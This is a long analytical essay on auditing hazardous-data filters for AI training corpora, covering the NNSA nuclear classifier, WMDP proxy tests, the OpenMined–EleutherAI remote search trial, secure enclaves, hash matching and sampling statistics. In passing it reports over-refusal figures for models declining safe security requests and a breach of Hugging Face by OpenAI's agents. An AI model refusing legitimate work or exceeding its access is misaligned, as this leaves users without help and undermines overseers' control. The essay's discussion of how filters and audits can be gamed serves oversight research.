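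A ban on every tie would exclude too many people, as a project on DNA screening shows. Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers have asked for part of a dangerous organism. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million sequences through four screening tools and used the combined results as the first draft of a shared standard. The makers of all four tools helped write the paper, and each would benefit from a standard that matched its own product, but they also know more than almost anyone about where the tools fail. The group limits the risk by requiring a scientific citation for every risk assessment in a proposed change, and it concedes that the tools have no inherent authority. A sensible rule for auditing filters would require specialists to disclose their ties and bar them from auditing any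 label or design they worked on.

### Making better use of the experts there are

A mixed team is the obvious answer to the range of skills, and Greene and colleagues note that groups tend to make better decisions than individuals. But a small panel can lack an important opinion purely by chance. Two of the eight experts who assessed one student project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would agree with them, the chance that a random panel of five contains none of those experts is

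(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%

For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. Discussion is unlikely to make up for this, because groups that start in agreement tend to become more certain. Greene and colleagues recommend that members form their views in private and state them before any debate. An auditor could also keep those first labels so that readers of the final report can see how divided the panel was.

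Written rubrics help where the science is settled enough to write down. The rubric that Alexanian and colleagues describe reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses, but by only 10.7% across the whole collection. In Greene's study, students rated each project before and after answering detailed questions based on official US guidance, and on average their ratings did not change. A rubric can also lead people to agree on the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that their classifier based on written instructions did badly because harm is too nuanced to specify that way, and human readers could have the same difficulty.

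A small reference set would let an auditor test a filter without labelling thousands of documents. Several experts would label a few hundred documents, including borderline ones, and an independent body would keep the labels secret from developers. In a similar test of DNA screening, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent unlabelled test sequences to the makers of screening tools, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, because of a difference in definition or method. Would-be auditors could take the same kind of test, and their results would be more direct evidence of competence than a degree or a job title.

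Such a set covers only a few subjects and measures recall imprecisely. A filter that caught 294 of 300 hazardous documents would have a measured recall of 98%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 96% to 99%. The set would lose its value if a developer trained a classifier on it, and it would also be a concentrated collection of hazardous text.

AI systems could do the first reading and pass only the doubtful documents to experts. Li and colleagues compared AI scores with expert scores using weighted kappa, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. When they asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly how workable a set of instructions was, its agreement with the experts was 0.548. Breaking the task into a checklist raised this to 0.764, not far below the 0.820 that the experts achieved with one another. However, the system searches the web for each technical claim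 to judge how much an answer adds to public knowledge, so an auditor who used it on a removed document would send pieces of that document to a search engine.

An AI reader may also refuse the work. Saebo and colleagues tested seven models whose weights are not public, and five of them refused every risky request, along with 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The requests were for security work, and models may refuse less often when asked to label a document, but a model that refuses to label the most dangerous documents is little use to an auditor. An auditor could avoid this by running an open-weight model on an isolated machine. The developer might instead offer one of its own models with the refusals removed, but if the same model had labelled the filter's training examples, it would probably make the same mistakes as the filter.

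Experts would never see a hazardous document that the AI reader wrongly marked as harmless. To find out how often this happens, the auditor would have to give the experts a random sample of the documents marked harmless. Real hazards in that sample would again be far rarer than the experts' own false alarms.

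## Indicator lists, proxies and synthetic tests in place of secret knowledge

Even an expert university scientist cannot compare a document with knowledge that a government keeps secret. Cleared auditors can, but clearances take months and may leave an auditor unable to explain the findings to the developer. Another approach is to use two groups, so that nobody both knows the secret and sees the corpus. The group that knows the secret gives the other group a stand-in that is safe to share, such as a list of subjects or a test on related but less dangerous material.

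Suppose a soft-drink company fears that its secret formula has leaked into a developer's corpus. It could give an auditor a list of 200 words common in drink recipes, most of them unrelated to the formula. The auditor would search for documents containing several of those words and count how many the developer's filter had left in. This would reveal almost nothing about the formula to the auditor or about the corpus to the company. But if the company had left the formula's most unusual ingredients off the list to protect the secret, the auditor could search carefully and still miss the formula.

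### Flag, refer, decide

The US Department of Energy already divides knowledge this way to protect nuclear secrets in government files. In its public booklet on Restricted Data, the department tells officials at other agencies which documents they should refer to it, but warns that the booklet "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified".

An official flags a document if it came from the department or one of its predecessors, has a nuclear marking, or uses a listed term in a relevant context. The list gives a context for each term because many of the terms also have ordinary meanings. (The soft-drink company's list might include "bottle", but only in connection with manufacturing.) The official then refers the document to the department and does not need to know which category of secret it might contain. If the department's own reviewers find no nuclear secrets, they tell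 the agency that it is free to release the document.

The department prefers too many referrals to too few, and officials face no penalty for referring a harmless document. It also tells them not to rely on their own judgement. People become careless because so much has been published about nuclear weapons, and many mistakes happen when an official notices a listed term in the right context but wrongly decides it is harmless. An auditor who knows some physics might be especially tempted to do this.

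The method would need changes before an auditor could use it on a corpus. The department wrote the booklet for officials who handle classified documents, where a nuclear term is a strong signal. On the web, the same term might appear in a news report, a novel or a school physics lesson. If the list flagged just 0.1% of the 375 million retained documents in the earlier illustration, the department would receive 375,000 referrals, which would take one person about 15 years at five minutes each. An auditor would have to refer a random sample of a few hundred instead.

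Like a cleared auditor, the department could reveal a secret just by confirming that a particular web page contained one. It could avoid this by reporting only a total for the whole sample, such as 4 documents out of 300. The auditor could then judge roughly how well the filter had worked, but the developer would not know which pages to delete. The developer could instead delete every flagged document without asking the department. This would reveal nothing, but it would also remove a lot of harmless physics and history.

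### A nuclear classifier built from a shareable list

The best-known attempt to divide knowledge between a government and an AI developer is the classifier Anthropic built with NNSA, the US nuclear warhead agency. In April 2024 NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's Claude would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

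After a year of testing, the two organisations began work on the classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. NNSA supplied a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build the classifier. The classifier screens users' conversations with Claude, not training data, but a developer could build a document filter in much the same way.

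Testing the classifier was harder because NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private. Anthropic therefore generated synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless, from examples NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

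NNSA's check makes this better evidence than a test a developer designs and marks alone. But NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and the test, so any subject NNSA left out was probably missing from both. The score would also be too high if the last round of testing reused prompts from earlier rounds.

An auditor of training data may not need synthetic examples. Anthropic used them mainly to avoid showing private conversations to the government, and that reason does not apply to public web pages. With the developer's consent, NNSA staff could label a sample of real documents from the removed set. Real documents would also avoid the mismatch between synthetic and real text that Chen and colleagues suspected in their tests.

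Once deployed, the classifier also made mistakes that had not appeared in the test. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic reports that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Both results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rate for real conversations. A corpus contains a lot of news about nuclear weapons, and a filter that checks one page at a time lacks the context that the second tool got from seeing several conversations together.

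Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier has anything to detect. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she calls Anthropic's promise about nuclear weapons "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is strongest for classified details that have never leaked, and weaker if a model can do harm by combining public documents or if its training data contains leaked ones. Screening conversations cannot settle whether Claude's training data contained any secrets.

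### What a test of 300 prompts can show

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and missed the other 5.2%. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% as benign conversations wrongly labelled harmful, but later corrected the mistake.

Anthropic published these percentages without the number of prompts of each kind, but the mixture can be worked out. The following figures are derived from the percentages and are not Anthropic's own. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

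0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962, which gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, between 71% and 75% of the prompts were harmful. A test of 300 prompts would therefore have contained about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. Nearly all the text in a corpus is harmless, so the error rate on benign text matters most for a corpus, but the test measured that rate on the smaller group.

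Zero errors in 81 attempts does not mean that the true error rate is zero. A classifier with a false-positive rate of *f* would get all 81 right with probability (1 − *f*)⁸¹. Setting this to 5%, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence, gives

(1 − *f*)⁸¹ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3.6%

The test therefore cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%. The table below applies several possible rates to a corpus of a billion documents. It assumes that one document in a thousand is hazardous, which is surely too high for nuclear weapons alone, and that the classifier detects 94.8% of them. The last column gives the number of benign test items the classifier would have to label without error to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate is no higher than the rate in that row.

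| False-positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are hazardous | Benign test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 36 million | about 3% | 81 |
| 1% | 10 million | about 9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | about 49% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | about 90% | about 30,000 |

The classifier would also miss about 52,000 hazardous documents in every row. The calculation shows how little a small test can establish about a large corpus. It is not a forecast, because web pages differ from chat prompts and the true rates could be better or worse.

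A classifier can be good enough to filter a corpus but not to guide an audit of it. A developer might accept even the worst rate in the table, which would mean losing 36 million harmless documents out of a billion. That is a smaller share than the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed, and that filter hardly affected general knowledge. An auditor who wanted experts to read the flagged documents could not accept that rate, because about 37 of every 38 would be harmless.

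### Proxy tests and what they leave out

A proxy test measures knowledge that is close to the hazard but safer to publish. The standard example is WMDP, which both main filtering studies used. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote it because earlier tests of hazardous knowledge were private and covered only a few ways of causing harm (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biology (1,520), cyber security (2,225) and chemistry (412), but not nuclear weapons.

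Some questions cover precursors (earlier research that more dangerous work would build on). Others cover neighbours (less sensitive facts from the same topic) or single components of something that is dangerous only when complete. The team hoped that a model without this knowledge would also lack the dangerous knowledge that depends on it.

Publishing such a test risks teaching people what it measures, so Li, Pan and colleagues screened the questions. Experts flagged any they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concern was about those subjects. The team also assessed the test against US export controls, with help from outside lawyers.

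During screening, the team removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information, and kept them as a private test. It then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge, to two open-weight models. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and the other's fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

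This is a good example of divided knowledge because readers can learn that the proxy tracked the hazard without seeing the sensitive questions. But the evidence covers only two models and one subject, and with 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The same project produced both sets of questions, so they probably have the same gaps.

The result may not apply to filtering. The unlearning method also removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology, and a method that damages a whole field should lower scores on the proxy and the hazard together. A filter removes documents one at a time, so it could remove most of the text behind the public questions and still leave a few pages about the hazard itself. In the soft-drink example, a developer could delete every ordinary recipe book but miss one page with the formula. The model would do badly on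 general questions about making drinks but might still reproduce the formula, especially if the page appeared in the corpus many times.

Unlearning can also cause a low score, as can filtering, refusal training and lack of ability. A developer could train a model on an unfiltered corpus, then apply unlearning and get a WMDP score close to guessing. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop people from retraining an open-weight model to recover what it lost. An auditor who relied on the score could therefore approve a filter that was never used, for a model whose hazardous knowledge is easy to restore.

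The team claims only that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. It adds that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. After filtering, a high score is more useful to an auditor than a low one, because it is a good reason to look for missed documents, while a low score is weaker evidence that there are none.

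### Choosing a subject with fewer secrets

WMDP could draw on plenty of publishable biology close to the hazard, but tests for nuclear weapons knowledge are harder to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes how secrecy prevents developers from designing good nuclear tests or deciding which results should count as dangerous. It proposes developing tests that use no sensitive or classified information.

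One way to test a model without secret knowledge is to focus on how weapons materials are protected instead of how weapons work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) argue that much can be done without discussing the technical details of a device. They write that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude weapon from public information, but would first need nuclear material, most of which is in heavily guarded facilities. A tester could therefore check whether a model helps someone steal material or sabotage a nuclear plant. Their report draws on industry-funded workshops with AI developers and nuclear security experts.

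This is more promising for testing models than for auditing filters. According to Case Lackner and Kara, experts worried mainly that a model could draw conclusions from many public documents about nuclear sites, such as regulatory applications and environmental assessments. Almost all of these documents are harmless alone, so a filter that judged them one by one would keep them. Removing them all would take out much of the public record on nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum also finds it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation, and considers the effectiveness of data filtering an open question.

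Focusing on facilities and materials doesn't avoid secrecy entirely either. The Forum writes that this focus can effectively avoid the need for classified information, but later notes that much of the critical information about facility protection is sensitive or classified. Testers can design general scenarios without that information, but they would again need somebody with access to it to check whether a model's plan would defeat the real defences of a particular site.

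### Whether the stand-in matches the secret

An auditor who uses a stand-in cannot check how well it matches the secret information it replaces. If NNSA forgot a subject when it wrote its indicator list, an auditor working from that list would not notice. NNSA might also leave out a subject deliberately because naming it would reveal too much. A shareable list could therefore omit the most sensitive subjects, and a filter could pass every available test while leaving documents on those subjects in the corpus.

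A partial remedy is to broaden the list by naming general subjects that include the secret ones. A broader list reveals less and also catches documents that the agency did not think of, though it produces more false alarms. Publishing the list would let outside experts look for omissions, but the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications about AI and nuclear threats may create "significant information and attention hazards". The Department of Energy evidently considered that risk acceptable for its booklet, whose terms are mostly too general to teach anyone how to build anything.

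A stronger remedy is to have someone who knows the secret measure the gap and publish only its size, as WMDP did with its 122 private questions. NNSA could write test documents on subjects it had kept off the shared list and run the developer's classifier on them inside a secure facility. If the classifier caught 95% of the documents on listed subjects but only 60% of those on unlisted subjects, the auditor would know that the list was too narrow without learning what it lacked. The developer could then lower the classifier's threshold or ask for a broader list. This seems feasible, since NNSA has already tested whole models in a secure environment and a classifier is usually much smaller.

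The auditor would still have to trust whoever ran that test. Because NNSA helped build the classifier, a laboratory that had no part in the work would be a better choice to run it. It is normal for auditors to rely on other people's expertise to some extent. An accountant checking a mining company's books, for example, relies on a geologist's estimate of how much ore is in the ground. But the accountant can usually hire a second geologist, while very few organisations can give a second opinion on nuclear weapon design.

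Such an arrangement also depends on the government's willingness to continue it. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The result of that review is not publicly known. An indicator list would remain usable after a partnership ended, but nobody with access to the secrets would update it or check new versions of the classifier.

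The problem is much smaller for openly published biology, chemistry and cyber security, where uncleared experts can read the hazardous papers, compare them with the proxy and point out what it lacks. These experts still need access to the documents, so in those fields a proxy mainly reduces how many people have to read hazardous text and how often.

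## Checking a corpus without reading it

Proxies reduce how much hazardous text people read, but somebody still has to check the corpus itself. An auditor can do part of this remotely by writing a search program for the developer to run on the corpus. The auditor receives only a summary of the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, documentation and other information about how a developer built a system. It lists data evaluations among the checks that need this access, because even full access to a model's weights does not make them possible. A remote search gives the auditor a limited form of outside-the-box access while the documents stay with the developer.

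### The OpenMined–EleutherAI trial

EleutherAI tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that writes software for analysing private data. Bejan and Huebner published the results on 31 October that year in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*.

EleutherAI played the role of the developer and hosted a corpus of over 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, that the outside evaluator could not read. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, supplied an unpublished dataset with a lot of sensitive information about three biological agents. The team chose fairly benign agents to stand in for dangerous pathogens: *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium common in basic research; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless to most adults but can make children and elderly people ill.

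The trial used OpenMined's PySyft software and had five steps:

1. The developer gave the evaluator mock data, meaning invented documents in the same format as the real ones.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. The developer reviewed the code and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved code ran on the hidden corpus.
5. The developer inspected the results and released a summary, without the documents.

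The example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), uses two servers to keep the real data away from the evaluator. The evaluator can reach only the server with the mock data. The server with the real data is inside the developer's network, and a member of the developer's staff forwards approved results from it.

The evaluator used TF-IDF, a standard search method that scores a document highly if the search term is common in it and rare in the rest of the corpus. The first three columns of figures below are EleutherAI's, and the last applies those percentages to 200,000 documents.

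| Search term | Share of corpus returned | Precision | Recall | Implied number returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 20 |
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 60 |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because writers refer to that organism in fewer ways. For RSV, about nine in ten of the returned documents were irrelevant.

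EleutherAI writes that the evaluation flagged "roughly 60 documents", but the published percentages imply a total of about 140. The 60 may refer to a single search. The RSV and influenza searches may also have returned many of the same documents, since both viruses infect the airways, but even complete overlap would leave about 80.

If the percentages are right, the three searches found about 35 of some 53 relevant documents. EleutherAI reports that many of the documents they missed were about products and reagents. The team wanted to know only whether the corpus contained the agents, and the trial established that. An auditor of a filter needs to know how much hazardous text remains, which is harder to determine. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* was also about 2,000 times larger than the one in the trial.

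The team could calculate recall only because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know this, so an empty result could mean either that the corpus was clean or that the search had missed relevant documents. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators must measure a search's performance on other data before running it remotely. This early trial of the procedure provides little evidence of how well such searches would work on a frontier developer's corpus. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use OpenMined's software, partly to inform voluntary standards.

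### What the developer still controls

The trial's procedure protects the developer much better than the auditor. The developer reads the code before it runs and so learns what the auditor is looking for. A dishonest developer could delete the matching documents from its copy before running the search. It could also reject an awkward query by claiming that the answer would reveal a trade secret, and the auditor couldn't check that claim. If the search terms came from a government's indicator list, the developer would see those too.

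The developer also sees the results first. EleutherAI's staff inspected them with what the report calls their "domain expertise and strategic context" before releasing anything. This review can prevent the release of hazardous text, but it also lets a developer withhold or soften an embarrassing result.

The most serious gap is that the auditor cannot tell whether the hidden corpus is the one that trained the model. EleutherAI and OpenMined acknowledge this and leave it to future work to show that a search used "the data promised for analysis". Nobody in the trial had a reason to cheat, but a developer would if its release date depended on the audit.

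### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, could solve some of these problems. It is a protected part of a computer that can process data without letting the computer's owner read it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small 2024 pilot by OpenMined and staff from the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it, even though they were all on the same call and had no real secrets to protect.

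In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first of its kind. Outside evaluators tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute and from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

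The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave achieves this. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The chip signs the fingerprint, and this signed statement is an attestation. If the software's source code is public, anyone can rebuild the program, compute its fingerprint, and compare it with the signed one before sending any data.

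Both trials tested models, but the same method could in principle search a corpus. Suppose an auditor and a developer agree on a program that outputs only the number of matching documents. Each checks the enclave's attestation. The developer then submits the encrypted corpus, and the auditor submits an encrypted list of search terms. The program returns a count, say 412 matches, and the enclave shuts down. The auditor gets the total without seeing any documents, and the developer cannot see the search terms or change the total.

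This approach still requires trust in the hardware. Trask and colleagues write that the guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In their trial, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not to help Google cheat. Users must also trust the lowest layers of the chip's software, which manufacturers keep private.

Enclaves have had security flaws too. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) mention direct attacks and side channels, through which a program leaks information indirectly, for example by how long it takes to run. They suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' chips so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But one broken enclave can leak the data, so every repetition adds risk. The trade-off is acceptable for a retained set that is almost all harmless, but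 much worse for a removed set.

Counting keywords takes little computing, but having a language model read every document takes a great deal. In Schnabl's prototype, which ran on ordinary processors, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. Newer graphics processors can run enclaves themselves, and Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5%.

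### Tying the corpus to the model

An enclave can prove that a particular program ran on files with a particular fingerprint, but not that a developer trained a model on those files. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its corpus before training, and an auditor could later check the files against it. This would stop the developer from swapping the files afterwards, but it would not show that training used those files and no others.

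Cryptographers are working on proofs of training, which would let a developer prove how it produced a model without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that this is much harder than proving that a model produced a given answer, because training is long, often involves randomness, and takes vastly more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof of the full process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. Its method instead certifies how well a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses after the developer can no longer change the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered. The method cannot show which documents the model was trained on.

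*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for checking that a company fine-tuned a model on an agreed dataset. The customer supplies that dataset and already knows what it contains, whereas an auditor of pretraining data has to rely on the developer to supply it. For now, auditors need logs and human observers to link a corpus to a model. An embedded evaluator who was present when training started could record which files the developer loaded. This would be weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, but it is possible today.

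### Matching known items

Investigators of child sexual abuse images have long had to find material that they should not look at. They use hash matching, in which software compares the fingerprints of unknown files with those of files that specialists have already identified. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method on LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images, which developers had used to train image generators.

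Thiel began with links that the dataset's own safety scores marked as suspect. A matching service compared the images with known abuse material, and child-protection specialists verified the results, so the researchers did not have to view the images. They reported more than 3,000 suspected entries, of which outside bodies confirmed about 1,000. The total was a minimum, because many links no longer worked and matching finds only images that somebody has already listed. The dataset's makers took it offline.

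The fingerprints in this work are mostly perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. Roughly equivalent software for text compares short runs of words, so it can detect a copy with a few edits. It misses the same information when it is reworded or translated. The model-written rewrites in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, probably shared few long phrases with the original papers. Software that compares meaning would catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag harmless documents on the same subject, so auditors would again need an expert.

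Auditors also have no agreed list of hazardous documents to match against. Child-protection bodies can list an image because it is illegal no matter who holds it, but the hazard in a virology paper depends on who reads it and what they already know. A list would also create an attention hazard by pointing to the most dangerous pages on the web. Fingerprints conceal a private file fairly well, but anyone with the list could fingerprint public web pages and see which ones matched.

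Hash matching still has two good uses in an audit. A government could check a corpus for leaked files that it already knows about, preferably inside an enclave so that its list of files stays secret. An auditor could also fingerprint every document the filter removed and search the retained documents for copies. Web pages often appear in a corpus several times with small differences, and a filter might remove one copy and keep another. The auditor could count these failures without reading any of the documents.

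### Yes-or-no answers

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem with nuclear warheads. They may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real weapon, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal secrets about the design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, analyses it internally, and shows only a green or red light. British and Norwegian scientists developed one in a joint project that began in 2007.

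The country that owns the warhead worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged the device's light. One remedy is for both sides to design the device together and build several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart. Publishing the source code of an enclave's software serves much the same purpose.

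An information barrier works because both sides can agree on a physical property to check, such as whether a container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. Plutonium emits characteristic radiation that its owner cannot disguise by rearranging the warhead. Hazardous instructions have no such signature, since two versions of the same method may share almost no sentences. A barrier for documents would have to rely on a keyword list or a classifier, and its result would be wrong whenever the list or classifier was wrong.

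It would also be more useful to ask whether the number of matches exceeds an agreed limit than whether there are any. Almost any large corpus contains at least one hazardous document, so a device that looked for one would nearly always show red. Even with a limit on matches, an auditor who could ask unlimited questions could single out one document among a billion with 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

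Like auditors who may be given the wrong corpus, arms inspectors may be given the wrong container. An information barrier can confirm that a container holds plutonium, but inspectors need seals and records to know that the container came from a deployed missile.

### How much somebody still has to read

All these methods depend on a search that recognises hazardous text, and somebody has to read documents to find out whether it does. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 documents chosen at random from the retained set and none is hazardous. The same calculation as for the nuclear classifier's benign prompts gives the largest hazardous share, *p*, that fits this result at 95% confidence:

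(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%

If an auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 documents from the retained set and finds none hazardous, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the set is hazardous. In a set of a billion documents, up to a million hazardous ones could still remain. Reaching this weak conclusion would take 250 hours at five minutes per sampled document.

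Stronger conclusions quickly become impractical to reach. In the earlier illustration, a good filter missed about one document in 46,000. To show that a filter was at least that good, an auditor would have to read about 137,000 random documents without finding a hazard. That would take one person five and a half years, and it assumes the reader makes no mistakes.

An auditor can find missed documents much faster by reading those the classifier nearly removed, which scored just below its threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose a retained set of a billion documents includes 100,000 missed ones, with half among the million documents scoring closest to the threshold and the other half scattered through the rest.

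| What the auditor reads | Hazardous documents expected | Typical conclusion, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 documents from the whole set | 0.3 | At most about 1 million missed documents in the whole set, if none turns up |
| 3,000 documents near the threshold | 150 | About 42,000 to 58,000 missed documents near the threshold |
| 300 documents near the threshold | 15 | About 30,000 to 80,000 missed documents near the threshold |

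Reading near the threshold turns up 500 times as many missed documents for the same effort, so it also exposes the reader to 500 times as much hazardous text. Someone who reads 3,000 random documents will most likely see nothing dangerous, but someone who reads 3,000 near the threshold will finish with about 150 hazardous documents in their memory or notes. A sample a tenth that size gives a less precise estimate but still shows that the filter missed tens of thousands of documents, with a tenth of the exposure. The auditor could reduce each reader's exposure further by dividing the sample among several people.

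An auditor can't learn anything about the other 50,000 missed documents from either sample near the threshold. Some hazardous text scores far below the threshold because the classifier doesn't recognise it, and some never gets a score because the keyword list clears it first. An auditor could run the classifier on everything the list cleared, but would still need a random sample to look for text that both miss.

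How much an auditor has to read therefore depends on what they want to show. To show that a filter misses too much, they can read documents that scored near the threshold and stop after finding an agreed number of hazardous ones. In the example above, finding ten would mean reading about 200 documents, which would take about 17 hours. Showing that the filter misses very little requires sampling from the whole retained set and reading tens of thousands of documents, nearly all of them harmless.

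## What auditors may copy, keep and publish

After examining a removed set, an auditor has notes, labels, counts and a memory of what the documents contained. In the US, financial auditors must keep their notes and evidence, called working papers, for seven years so that others can check the work. If an auditor of hazardous-data filtering did the same, the working papers could include the text that the developer had removed.

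### Sorting what an audit produces

The size of an audit product is a poor guide to how hazardous it is. In the earlier example, an auditor read 3,000 documents near the classifier's threshold and found about 150 hazardous ones. The web addresses of those 150 would fit on a few sheets of paper. Without this list, someone searching the same retained set at random would have to read about 1.5 million documents to find as many, which would take 125,000 hours at five minutes each.

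A sensible plan would leave the training text where it is stored and let auditors take away only material that is of little use without that text.

| Product | Hazard | Who should hold it | For how long | What its destruction costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | High | The developer, which already has them | Until nobody can still challenge the audit | Nobody can label the sample again |
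| Excerpts | High | Nobody | Until the end of the reading session | Little, if the document survives |
| Labels | Low for a bare "hazardous", high for an explanation of what would work | The auditor holds bare labels, the developer holds explanations | Seven years | Nobody can find out whether the auditor judged badly |
| Document identifiers | Low for a row number in the corpus, high for a web address | The auditor holds row numbers only | Seven years | Nobody can match a label to its document |
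| Hashes | Low if made with a secret number | The auditor | Seven years | Nobody can prove that the documents are unchanged |
| Search queries | Low for general terms, high for the details of a method | The auditor | Seven years, or until the audit ends if detailed | Nobody can repeat the search |
| Classifier copies | Moderate | The developer | As long as the model is in use | Nobody can rerun the filter |
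| Logs of the auditor's AI tools | As high as the documents | The developer, on an isolated machine | Until the audit ends | Nobody can see why the tool chose a label |
| Statistics | Usually very low | The public | Indefinitely | Readers have only the auditor's word |
| Conclusions | Usually very low | The public | Indefinitely | The audit no longer informs anyone |

An excerpt can be more dangerous than the full document because it isolates the hazardous part, so recording the row and paragraph numbers is safer than copying the text. Someone with a copy of the classifier could reword a hazardous document until the classifier stopped flagging it. The auditor can instead keep a cryptographic hash of the classifier, which is enough to show later that the developer has not replaced it.

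Overly specific statistics are hazardous. If an auditor published that the filter missed 40% of documents about a named toxin, attackers would know what to ask the model about. The auditor could publish the overall miss rate and give the breakdown by topic only to the developer.

### The auditor's own AI tools

Auditors already rely on AI to review large amounts of evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They added that these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers.

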